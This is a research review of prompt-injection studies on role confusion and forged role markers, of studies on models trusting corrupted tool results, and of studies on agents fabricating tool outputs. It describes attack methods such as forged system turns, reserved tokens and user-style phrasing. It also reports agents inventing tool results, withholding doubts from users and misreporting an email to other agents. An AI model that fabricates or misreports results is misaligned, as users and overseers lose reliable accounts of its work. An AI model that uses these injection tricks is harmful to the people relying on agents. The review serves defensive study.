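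User-attributing templates might simply be better attacks, for reasons unrelated to Userness. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success p when the others stay the same:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84D_user − 0.64D_tool

Here U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. D_user equals 1 if the template attributes the command to the user, and D_tool equals 1 if it attributes the command to a tool. The baseline is a template that attributes the command to the assistant. For templates that attribute the command to the same speaker, a 0.1 increase in Userness multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by about 1.8. Attributing the command to a tool roughly halves the odds compared with the baseline.

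### From prediction to cause

Ye and colleagues measured Userness before the agent replied, so the agent's obedience can't have caused it. But a template that resembles a chat header might both raise Userness and separate the command from the rest of the page, and that separation could itself make the agent more likely to obey. The regression accounts for the declared speaker but not for this separation.

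The paper's best evidence that style itself matters comes from another attack, in which text that sounded like a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% after the researchers reworded the same argument in an ordinary style. But the rewording could have changed more than the role the probe detected. A more direct test would change the hidden states only along the direction the probe reads and measure whether the model obeys more or less often. *Readable Before Actionable* makes the same point about its own probe, whose association with attack outcomes is a reason to run such a test but does not establish an effect.

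Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a similar association in two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. The researchers, who work at the security company Operant AI, placed injected text in a part of the user's message labeled as external content and measured the text's Systemness, the probability the probe assigns to the system role. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed.

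A detector trained to spot injections showed the opposite pattern. On Qwen, its AUROC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. A model may more easily reject an attack that it clearly represents as an attack. Role probes seem to track something closer to the attack's influence on the reply.

But part of this difference could come from how Gupta and Tembey built their set of attacks. They took attacks that had failed, added a sentence presenting the instruction as authoritative, and kept versions that then worked. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. The added sentence could raise Systemness whether or not Systemness helps the attack succeed.

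### The same claim under different roles

If role markers had almost no effect, moving the same text from one role to another should barely change what a model does. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), using false statements rather than commands. They inserted an error, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning about a problem and kept the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning.

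In the baseline condition, the false claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, the researchers added an exact copy as a user message, as a calculator's result, or as a system message with a "memory" tag around it. They counted how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong. The table shows the rates for five of their nine models on arithmetic problems, with 30 problems per model.

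| Model | Reasoning only | Copy from user | Copy from calculator | Copy in system "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |

Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, including logic puzzles. In 10 of them, at least one change of role produced a statistically significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 12 remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Repetition doesn't explain the effect, at least on Qwen2.5-72B, where a second copy inside the model's reasoning raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%.

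The Llama result suggests that models respond to more than style. The model pointed out the error 60% of the time when a false claim came from the user, but only 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from a calculator. However, it often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and none of the role changes significantly affected the accuracy of the final answers from Llama or Qwen2.5-72B. The role therefore affected whether the model explicitly criticized the claim, but this doesn't show that it would affect whether the model obeys a command.

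Wording mattered in this study too. On Qwen2.5-72B, marking off the copied claim without assigning it to any role raised the correction rate to 33% with square brackets and 40% with a meaningless tag. A system message with the "memory" tag reached 70%, but one with a nonsense word as its tag reached only 30%, so the system role by itself did no better than square brackets. Most of the benefit came from the word "memory", the kind of plain-text cue that Ye and colleagues found to be powerful.

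The role in which a claim appeared also had a large effect on whether the model accepted it. Chen and colleagues inserted false claims into problems that the models had solved correctly. When the claim appeared in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the model adopted it in its final answer about 83% of the time on arithmetic problems. When it came from the user, the calculator or the system "memory", the rate was at most 3.3%. But a single sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not check it raised the rate to 70%.

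The relabeling and role-probe studies both included GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and relabeling had only weak effects on both. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak effect on GPT-OSS-20B to its high starting rate, which left little room for improvement. That explanation works less well for Qwen3-30B, which started at 53.3%. Copies from the user and the calculator made almost no difference to it, and only the "memory" copy helped. This would fit a model that relies more on wording than on role markers, although 30 problems are too few to establish that.

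### How style and markers can both matter

The results for forged markers seem to contradict Ye and colleagues more directly. With the text held fixed, reserved tokens raised an attack's success rate by 58 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 8 on Qwen3-8B. Zhan and colleagues also tested markers without reserved tokens. Capitalizing the first letter of such a marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and 10 on Qwen3-32B, but changed it by less than 5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. Qwen3-8B therefore recognizes the marker largely by its spelling, which has little effect on the other three model families.

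The apparent conflict arises partly because the teams varied different things. Ye and colleagues tested whether style or genuine markers had more influence on the hidden states when the two conflicted. Zhan and colleagues compared injections with identical wording, so all of them sounded equally like instructions. A cue that has less influence than style when the two conflict can still decide the outcome when style is held constant.

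The two teams also measured different things. Userness is an average over the words of a message, whereas an attack either succeeds or fails, and a small internal change may be enough to change the result. On GPT-OSS-20B, moving users' words from user markers to tool markers lowered their Userness by 12 points. If the regression from the agent test applied here, a drop of that size would cut the odds of a successful attack roughly in half. This estimate is rough because it applies a number from one experiment to another.

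A reserved token might also act as a learned signal that a new turn has begun, which the role probe does not detect. Style and markers would then both be evidence of who is speaking, and models could differ in how much weight they give to each.

A probe's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-72B's final layer to predict whether the model would point out the false claim. The probe was right 57% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even though the role had a large effect on the model's behavior. It used a single average over the last part of the input, while Ye and colleagues read individual tokens in the middle layers, so it could easily have missed a signal that their method would catch.

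Differences between models may account for the rest. The role-probe and reserved-token studies share only the Qwen family, and they tested different Qwen models. Their Qwen findings roughly agree, since the text of the markers accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B. Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B followed nearly every injection with or without reserved tokens, which fits this pattern. Neither study ran role probes on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS-36B, the models on which reserved tokens mattered most. Measuring Userness on Llama-3.1-8B with both encodings of the same markers would show whether the reserved token changes the role that the probe detects or affects the model in some other way.

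### Position and the system role

For the system role, position matters more than style, at least in GPT-OSS-20B. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system message, with genuine markers, 100 tokens into the sequence. Unmarked text at the beginning had a Systemness close to 100%, while the genuine system message had about 5%. The model seems to treat early text as system text regardless of content, probably because real system messages nearly always come first.

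The researchers also tested 160 prompts in which the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. The prediction is far from perfect, but it links the probe to ordinary conflicts between instructions as well as to attacks.

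### Text that sounds like program output

None of these studies measured what happens when someone types text that sounds like program output, such as a command followed by a row count. Ye and colleagues put user and assistant text inside tool markers, but did not put tool output inside user markers. Applying their results to fake execution contexts therefore requires inference.

If role confusion also works in this direction, the model would treat a fake terminal session in a user's message partly as a tool result, even between genuine user markers. In the agent test, presenting the command as a tool's output lowered its Userness and its chance of success, so an attacker trying to get a command followed should do better by writing like the user. The effect of a notice that claims to come from a system process is harder to predict. Placing it in the middle of a long web page would make it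 less likely to work on GPT-OSS-20B, but a forged system turn was very effective against Llama-3.1-8B when it contained reserved tokens.

Models often treat tool results as strong evidence, so a false report, such as a made-up row count, might be more believable if it looks like terminal output than if it reads like a remark from the user.

This idea may still hold despite the low adoption rates that Chen and colleagues found, even for false claims in a genuine calculator result, because their models could check the arithmetic and the logic puzzles themselves. A model that reads a row count for a file it has never opened has nothing to check the number against.

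## Why models believe the values that tools return

If a forged tool result contains only a false row count for a file of orders, such as 2,104, there is no command for the model to resist. Whether the user gets the false count depends on how much weight the model gives the result as evidence.

Models can reject some false values more easily than others. A model that reads "17 × 24 = 418" can do the multiplication itself and get 408. To check a row count, the model can only request another count, which also comes from a tool.

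### When the tool is the better bet

Trusting a tool over one's own working is often right. Suppose a model multiplies correctly with probability a, a calculator does so with probability t, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the odds that the calculator is right rather than the model are

t(1 − a) : a(1 − t)

With a = 0.9 and t = 0.99, the odds are 11 to 1 for the calculator. If someone tampers with the calculator so that it is right only half the time, the odds become 9 to 1 for the model. For the row count, a is close to zero, so the reported number is the best guess available even if the tool is unreliable.

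A model might accept false values for several reasons at once. Training may teach it that *t* is high, because printed output in ordinary text usually matches the code above it, and because tool-use training may reward the model for using what a tool returned. The value of *a* is low when the model can't check the answer itself. And if a prompt presents a record as the basis for the answer, the model may have no reason to weigh the record against anything else.

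### How often models adopt a false value

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often this happens. (They are a different team from the one that proposed Nameless Tokenization.) They gave 14 models three tools and corrupted what each tool returned:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
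- **Sub-agent.** The models asked a second model for summaries of 45 papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **Code executor.** The models wrote code for 300 arithmetic problems. The executor ran the code correctly, then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. A factor of about 1.025 turns 408 into 418.

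The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the final answer after the model had received it. The override rate is the same measure, but only for items the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
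| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is more worrying because a model that doesn't know an answer has good reason to use the tool's. In the arithmetic task, OpenAI's four models were right 85% to 94% of the time without a tool, but they gave up 49% to 60% of those correct answers when the executor returned a wrong number. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B gave up only 4.7%, but with search it adopted 67.7% of the false answers.

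The adoption rate depended heavily on whether the false answer was plausible. It fell from 68.0% to 12.6% when the planted value answered an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, and to 36.9% when the value was an invented name or an absurd number. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 were also tested with plausible false answers on 90 questions, and adopted them in 49% to 59% of cases.

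### Questions the model cannot check

Models are more likely to resist a corrupted value when they can check it. When the executor kept the correct sign, they adopted 20.5% of the corrupted sums and 64.4% of the corrupted products. The factors had up to three decimal places, so the products were harder to work out than 17 × 24. A reversed sign is easy to notice, and it reduced the adoption rate across all operations from 56.3% to 14.7%.

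Prior knowledge also helps models reject false values. Yang and colleagues found an adoption rate of 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. For summaries of scientific papers, the rate was 24.0% for well-known papers and 55.4% for papers published after every model's training cutoff. A model summarizing one of those new papers, like one reporting a row count, has little knowledge to check the tool's output against.

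But models' inability to check the values is only part of the reason they accept false ones. On search questions that the models could answer without a tool, the override rate was about 54% for unchanging facts and 56% for fast-changing ones. For example, all 14 models could answer without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey called Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

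### What training might contribute

In the text that models learn from, a number printed below a piece of code is usually what the code produced. Tutorials and notebooks contain many such pairs, and the author's next sentence often relies on the number. A model learning to predict that sentence would predict it better by relying on the number too. This is a conjectured explanation for why models believe the values that tools return. A direct test would compare models trained on text with accurate outputs against otherwise identical models trained on text with false ones.

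Tool-use training could have a similar effect. If the tools in training are nearly always right, training rewards the model for copying the values they return, without any added reward for treating those values as doubtful.

Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving three open-weight models further training on 194 successful examples with correct search results. GPT-OSS-20B then adopted false answers 12.1 percentage points more often, Gemma-4-31B 6.1 points less often, and Qwen3-30B about as often as before. If practice with accurate tools simply built up trust, all three should have adopted false answers more often. But these models had already had extensive training, so the effect of 194 more examples can't show where their trust first came from.

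The team also tried two fairly small training interventions to reduce the models' trust in search results, but neither eliminated it. The first showed the models pairs of responses to the same false search result and rewarded the response that resisted it, which reduced adoption of the false claims by only 1.1 to 4.7 points. The second used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with both true and false results in the training data. It lowered adoption in one model and slightly raised it in the other two.

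### Records that the prompt tells the model to use

Perhaps models trust a value because it arrives as a tool result. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this idea on Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. In each conversation, the model had to find the color code for an item with a meaningless name and answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN, which the prompt defined as not having enough basis to choose. The model had no way to work out the code, so the task is closer to the row count than to the multiplication.

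In the first two studies, the user asked the model to retrieve a particular record. The history then contained a tool call, a tool result with a record, a later statement by the assistant, and the final question. Bronder wrote the call and the result into the history without running a tool, so every tool result in his three main studies was forged.

The first study had 144 conversations in four versions, which differed in where the item's code appeared. Each version had 24 conversations with a false code and 12 with the correct one. The second study repeated the comparison between the tool result and the assistant's statement. The table shows how often the model gave the false code.

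| Where the false code appeared | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0/24 | not run | not run |
| Earlier assistant statement | 0/22 | 0/24 | not run |
| Tool result | 14/24 | 7/24 | 57/60 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15/24 | not run | not run |
| Plain text announced in the prompt | not run | not run | 60/60 |

(Two conversations in the first study had no score because the model made another tool call instead of answering.)

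If the seven adoptions in Study 2 had fallen at random among the 48 conversations, the probability of all seven being in the tool-result group would be C(24,7)/C(48,7), or 0.0047. The difference between the two positions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is much less certain, because the tool-result rate halved in four days for reasons Bronder could not identify.

When the tool result in Study 1 held the correct code, the model gave that code in 11 of 12 trials, so it was reading the record and not just favoring one color. The version marked "unchecked" also warned that retrieving a record does not verify it. These warnings did not reduce false answers, and with them the model gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials. With so few trials, this result may not hold up, but it is some evidence against the idea that a label is enough to make a model appropriately careful.

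### Why the third study changes the picture

The first two studies are weaker evidence than they seem that the tool channel itself makes a claim believable. Opus 5 gave the assistant's competing statement little weight. It abstained every time the code appeared only in that statement, even when the code was correct, just as it did when nobody had supplied a code. The user had also asked for a particular record, which only the tool result provided.

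In the third study, Bronder compared the tool result with a stronger alternative. The user's first message named two records and told the model to inspect both. The last message contained a tool result, then a record with the same fields in ordinary text, then the question. One of the two records gave a false code for the item, and the other described a different item. Bronder preregistered the prediction that the model would adopt the false code more often when it came from the tool result.

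The model gave the false answer in all 60 conversations when the claim appeared in plain text, and in 57 of 60 when it appeared in a tool result, abstaining in the other three. If the claim gained its credibility from the tool channel, moving it into plain text should have weakened it. In all three studies, the model adopted false codes only from records that the user's message had named, which suggests that the prompt's instruction to use a record matters more than the type of message the record arrives in.

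The study can't rule out that the tool channel adds something. A rate of 60 out of 60 leaves no room for the tool result to do better, and Anthropic's interface required the tool result to come first in the message. Bronder also didn't isolate the effect of naming the records. The model may also have recognized an artificial test and given the answer that seemed expected, or learned from Anthropic's tool-use training to rely on retrieved records.

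In a separate run before the first study, Bronder gave the model a tool that could look up the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. The tool was free and always right, and the prompt invited the model to use it, so this result is weak evidence about checks that take time or cost money.

All of this evidence comes from one model, one synthetic task and one author, who has not released the raw data and who used Opus 5 itself as one of his research assistants. The model had no evidence that any record was false, so it may have been doing what the user asked when it answered from the record. These results therefore do not show that it was gullible.

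### A case where the channel seems to matter

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with six models, presenting the same false material as a tool result, as information from the user, or as background under a "Context" heading. The adoption rates were 75.4%, 77.4% and 82.7% respectively for search, and 39.0%, 36.7% and 37.4% for the sub-agent. Both sets fit Bronder's third study, since the models adopted the material from plain text about as often as from the tool result, or more often.

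On arithmetic, by contrast, the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the code executor, but 1.8% when the user supplied them and 3.8% when they appeared as context. So presenting a false value as tool output can make it far more persuasive, at least for values the model can calculate.

This comparison doesn't isolate the tool channel either, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the versions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the interaction unfolded. In the tool version, the system message told the model to use the executor to solve the problem, and the model had usually just written a correct program. Someone who has written a correct program has reason to prefer its output to their mental arithmetic, and that reason doesn't apply to a bare number from the user.

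The same difference may explain why Qwen2.5-72B almost never adopted a false calculator result in the relabeling experiment by Chen and colleagues. In that experiment, the calculator result was an extra statement about a problem the model had already solved, whereas here the executor's output was the answer the model had been told to obtain.

### Worse than having no tool

A false tool result does more harm when the model would have succeeded without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received true results, misleading results, or no evidence, while keeping the prompt and available actions the same. It used three sets of tasks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages; FEVER, in which the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim; and GSM8K, a set of school math problems for which the agent had a calculator.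 The paper scored HotpotQA answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task and model | True results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

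In every row, the agent did better with no evidence than with misleading results. But a low score doesn't always mean that the agent believed something false. In the search tasks, the misleading results were passages from the wrong pages, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on them. It may have run out of steps while looking for something useful. The calculator is a cleaner test of belief. It shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation, so repeating it appeared to confirm the error.

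The agents recovered if the tool began returning correct results. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its score with true results throughout. These are old models, and the calculator test had only 100 problems, so the ordering of the scores matters more than the exact figures.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studies a situation much like the file of orders. Agents answered questions about small tables, and a program between the agent and its tools altered what the tools returned. The tables stayed intact, so the agent could have looked again and found the right answer. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B with $450,000, but the agent receives Store A with the same amount. Checking whether the amount is reasonable doesn't reveal the error, because the amount is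 correct.

Altering a tool's result cut the success rate of three agent frameworks running a GPT model from 92–99% to 59–67% across 118 tasks, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points. The altered result never reached the agent in 14% to 26% of runs, so the effect on the remaining runs was probably larger.

### Doubting a value and using it anyway

A model's reasoning often expresses doubt that its answer leaves out. Yang and colleagues examined 355 runs in which Qwen3-30B-Think had adopted a corrupted calculation. The reasoning mentioned some conflict in 312 runs and the correct value in 259, but the model never warned the user. A larger Qwen model mentioned a conflict in 96% of such runs and warned the user in 7%.

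Some of those conflicts concerned rounding or formatting, so the figures overstate how often the models questioned the value itself. OpenAI's models mentioned conflicts much less often, but their interface provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such remarks. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning. Without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which gave most of the warnings, the figure was 1.5%.

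Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when it used more hedging words after its first search. A model can write that a result looks odd and then continue as if the result were normal.

"Belief" seems the wrong word when the model has already computed the right number. The model may be treating the tool's output as the answer the task calls for, which fits both the instruction to use the executor and Bronder's results. Or it may be treating its own arithmetic as less reliable than the program, which is reasonable unless someone has corrupted the program.

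Yang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of three models just after they received a result that they went on to accept. A linear probe could distinguish correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993, though this may have been easy because some of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign or were about a hundred times too large. Shifting the hidden states further in the direction associated with corruption reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45%, but its share of correct answers rose only from 23% to 29%. The other two models gained little or no accuracy.

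### Prompts that ask for verification

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to check tool results. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The instructions were to compare the result with what the model already knew ("Compare"), to make a different kind of follow-up check if it saw a conflict ("Verify"), and to report conflicting evidence to the user ("Disclose"). The table shows how often the models still adopted false values.

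| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" also made the models doubt correct results. Their accuracy with honest tools fell from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for the sub-agent. "Verify" caused almost no loss of accuracy.

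Instructing models to verify results helped most where they had a way to check. It reduced the adoption rate from 21.6% to 8.0% for corrupted sums, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for corrupted logarithms. For papers published after the models' training data ended, the rate was 58.2% without the instruction and 58.3% with it. An instruction to verify a row count would probably not help either unless the model had another way to count the rows.

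Reliability labels did little better. Labeling search results as low-reliability and telling the models to consider the label lowered the adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.3%. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect from any label when the models did not receive that instruction.

Letting an agent retry a task may help more than telling it to check its answer. Tao and Yin ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on their 118 tasks and corrupted only the first relevant tool result. The agent succeeded in 89% of single attempts, and every time when it started again without seeing its first answer. When it instead received its first answer with an instruction to check it against the data, it succeeded 90% of the time, and a longer checklist raised this to 97%. Human reviewers examined 20 of the tasks and found that the automatic scorer had undercounted successes with the verification prompt, which worked as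 often as the plain retry on that subset. There is therefore little evidence that the instruction adds anything beyond a second attempt.

A model that rejects a false result also has to find another answer. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that ran each query twice and blocked the result if the two responses differed too much. On Qwen2.5-7B, the filter let through no corrupted results even when 70% of results were corrupt, but the agent's F1 score rose by only 5.9 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter lowered the score by 1.7 to 4.8 points. That model scored only 2.9 without any evidence, so it could rarely answer correctly on its own. A prompt warning both models that tools might be unreliable raised their scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

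Checking fails if the attacker also controls the check. When Tao and Yin allowed later tool results to be corrupt too, they found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. In a smaller experiment on public data, agents given clean evidence on a second attempt answered correctly in 95 of 96 runs, whether they started over or reviewed their earlier work. Agents given corrupted evidence never did. A second count of the orders therefore helps only if it reaches the file by a route the attacker can't alter, and the software around the model has to provide that route.

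## Outputs that the model makes up itself

A model can also invent a false row count with no attacker involved. When asked how many rows the file of orders has, it can write the command that would count them and then write "1,198" as the result before the command has run. That number is simulated output because the model predicted it instead of getting it from a program.

A base model has probably already learned from tutorials and notebooks that output follows a command, even though tool-use training doesn't teach it to predict results. The harness therefore has to stop the model after it writes a command, before it makes up the output.

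### Stopping after the call

Many agents use a plain-text format called ReAct. The model names a tool on a line that begins with "Action:", and the harness adds the result on a line that begins with "Observation:". The model eventually writes "Final Answer:". These labels are ordinary text, so the model can also write the observation line itself.

A stop sequence prevents the model from making up a tool's output. It is a string that makes the server end the generation as soon as the model produces it. If the harness sets "Observation:" as a stop sequence, the model stops after writing its tool call, and the harness runs the tool and fills in the real result.

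The parser, the part of the harness that looks for calls in the model's reply, can also catch made-up outputs. A strict parser runs the first call and discards everything after it, or rejects any reply that contains both a call and a final answer. A lenient parser may accept the final answer and never run the call.

With native function calling, the provider trains the model to write calls in a fixed format and to end its turn after each one. The provider's interface passes the call to the harness separately from the prose. Tool results arrive in messages with a different role, so the model has no obvious place to make one up. It can still skip the call and falsely tell the user, for example, that it counted the rows and found 1,198. A stop sequence can't prevent this, because the model never wrote a call to stop after.

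### A harness that discards the call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested models without these safeguards. Thirteen models handled requests about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, using simple programs that returned synthetic data. The harness used the ReAct format with no stop sequence. If a reply contained both an action and a final answer, the parser took the answer and ended the run.

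Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the model received no tool output but its answer still reported a tool's result or action. The table shows the rates for seven of the models, first as scored by a fixed rule and then as judged by another language model.

| Model | Runs with no tool call executed | Fabricated, by rule | Fabricated, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
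| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across the 13 models, the rule gave rates from 0.0% to 42.5%. These are lower bounds, since the rule missed about a third of the cases the judge flagged. GPT-4o-mini's row shows that an agent can go without a tool and still invent nothing. The rule did not count refusals, empty answers or statements of what the model intended to do.

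In 469 runs of the nine proprietary models, the harness executed no tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness discarded the call. The model was still wrong to report a result it didn't have, but a stricter parser would have run the call and returned a real result.

The interface made a large difference for Qwen2.5-14B, which called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with native function calling. Gurram's rates therefore describe particular models in one permissive harness. The models are also old, so the rates can't serve as estimates for current agents.

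Models might invent less when the tools are real. In a pilot, Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only GPT-4.1's rate changed much, falling 8.8 points from 23.8%. The outcomes differed in 33 pairs of runs. In 23 of those pairs, the model chose to call a tool in one run but not in the other, and it made that choice before any tool had run, so the tools did not cause most of the variation. The pilot used a separate set of tasks and does not cover tests in which another model generates the tool outputs.

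### From invention to observation

An invented result misleads the user when it appears in a final answer. In the middle of a task, it also misleads the model, because the harness adds the reply to the conversation that the model reads at the next step.

If the labels are plain text, an invented result appears on a line labeled "Observation:" where the real one would, even if the two differ. If they happen to match, the model receives exactly the same input as after a genuine run.

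With native function calling, a number the model invents stays in the assistant's turn, so it is correctly labeled as the model's own output. That label may not help much. In the relabeling experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B adopted false arithmetic claims far more often when they appeared in its own reasoning than when they came from the user or a calculator.

The signs of a guess can also disappear. Suppose the model writes "probably around 1,200 rows" in its reasoning, then states in its reply that the file has 1,198. A system that deletes reasoning between turns will keep only the reply, which gives the count as fact.

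Agents don't often go back and correct an earlier step. Gurram tested this by changing one argument of an agent's first call after the model had written it, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. In runs where the altered call executed without errors, the models failed 186 of the 277 tasks that they had solved without the change. The tool results in this test were real answers to the wrong query, but an agent that has invented an observation faces a similar problem, because it has to notice that something already in the transcript doesn't belong there.

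False reports also spread between agents. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of models that contacted outside organizations about a tool. Heifer, one of the organizations, sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 an explicit rejection. The model told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and they all adopted the claim. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly, but did not connect it with the claim. The false report came from a misread email rather than an invented tool result, but it was no easier for the other agents to detect.

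### Predicting what code would print

If a model writes "I ran this command and it printed 1,204" without having run the command, that is a claimed output, even if the file really has 1,204 rows. Writing "This command should print 1,204" would be an openly stated prediction.

Predicted outputs can be useful when they are presented as predictions, and programmers make such predictions whenever they read code. The standard test of this skill in language models has been CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. The model receives a function and an input and must give the exact output. The best models now score about 99%.

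A score of 99% on CRUXEval can be misleading. When Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) changed the inputs to the benchmark's functions in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, and it predicted all ten new outputs correctly for only 56.1% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables, which doesn't change what a program does. This would be consistent with GPT-5.2 having learned some of the published problems, but the experiment can't establish that.

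The models did worse when the new input made the program crash. GPT-5.2 identified the right error in 14.8% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano in 72.0%. Being prompted for an output value may have encouraged the models to supply one, and a user's question such as "what does this print?" could have the same effect.

The output of longer programs is harder for models to predict. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026; a different team from Chen, Su and colleagues) built 400 cases from contest problems, textbook algorithms and a library routine. Each case has one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. The models had to predict the exact output without tools. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and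 just after it.

| Model | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

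In one case, a short loop reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. The short input has 5 characters. The long one has 1,002, and its correct answer is 251,502. A model has to carry the total through every step or find a shortcut. Accuracy dropped on the longer inputs, but not because of length alone, since those inputs also changed the numbers and the paths through the code.

The last row is the most relevant to invented results, because a model that writes a call and its result in a single pass may not reason between them. With little reasoning, even GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong more than half the time on short runs.

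Training can improve these predictions. Meta trained its Code World Model partly on line-by-line records of Python programs running. *CWM* (2025) reports that the model's predicted steps for CRUXEval functions exactly match the real ones more than 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that adding such records to a smaller version's training raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on a test of fixing real software bugs stayed at about 18%.

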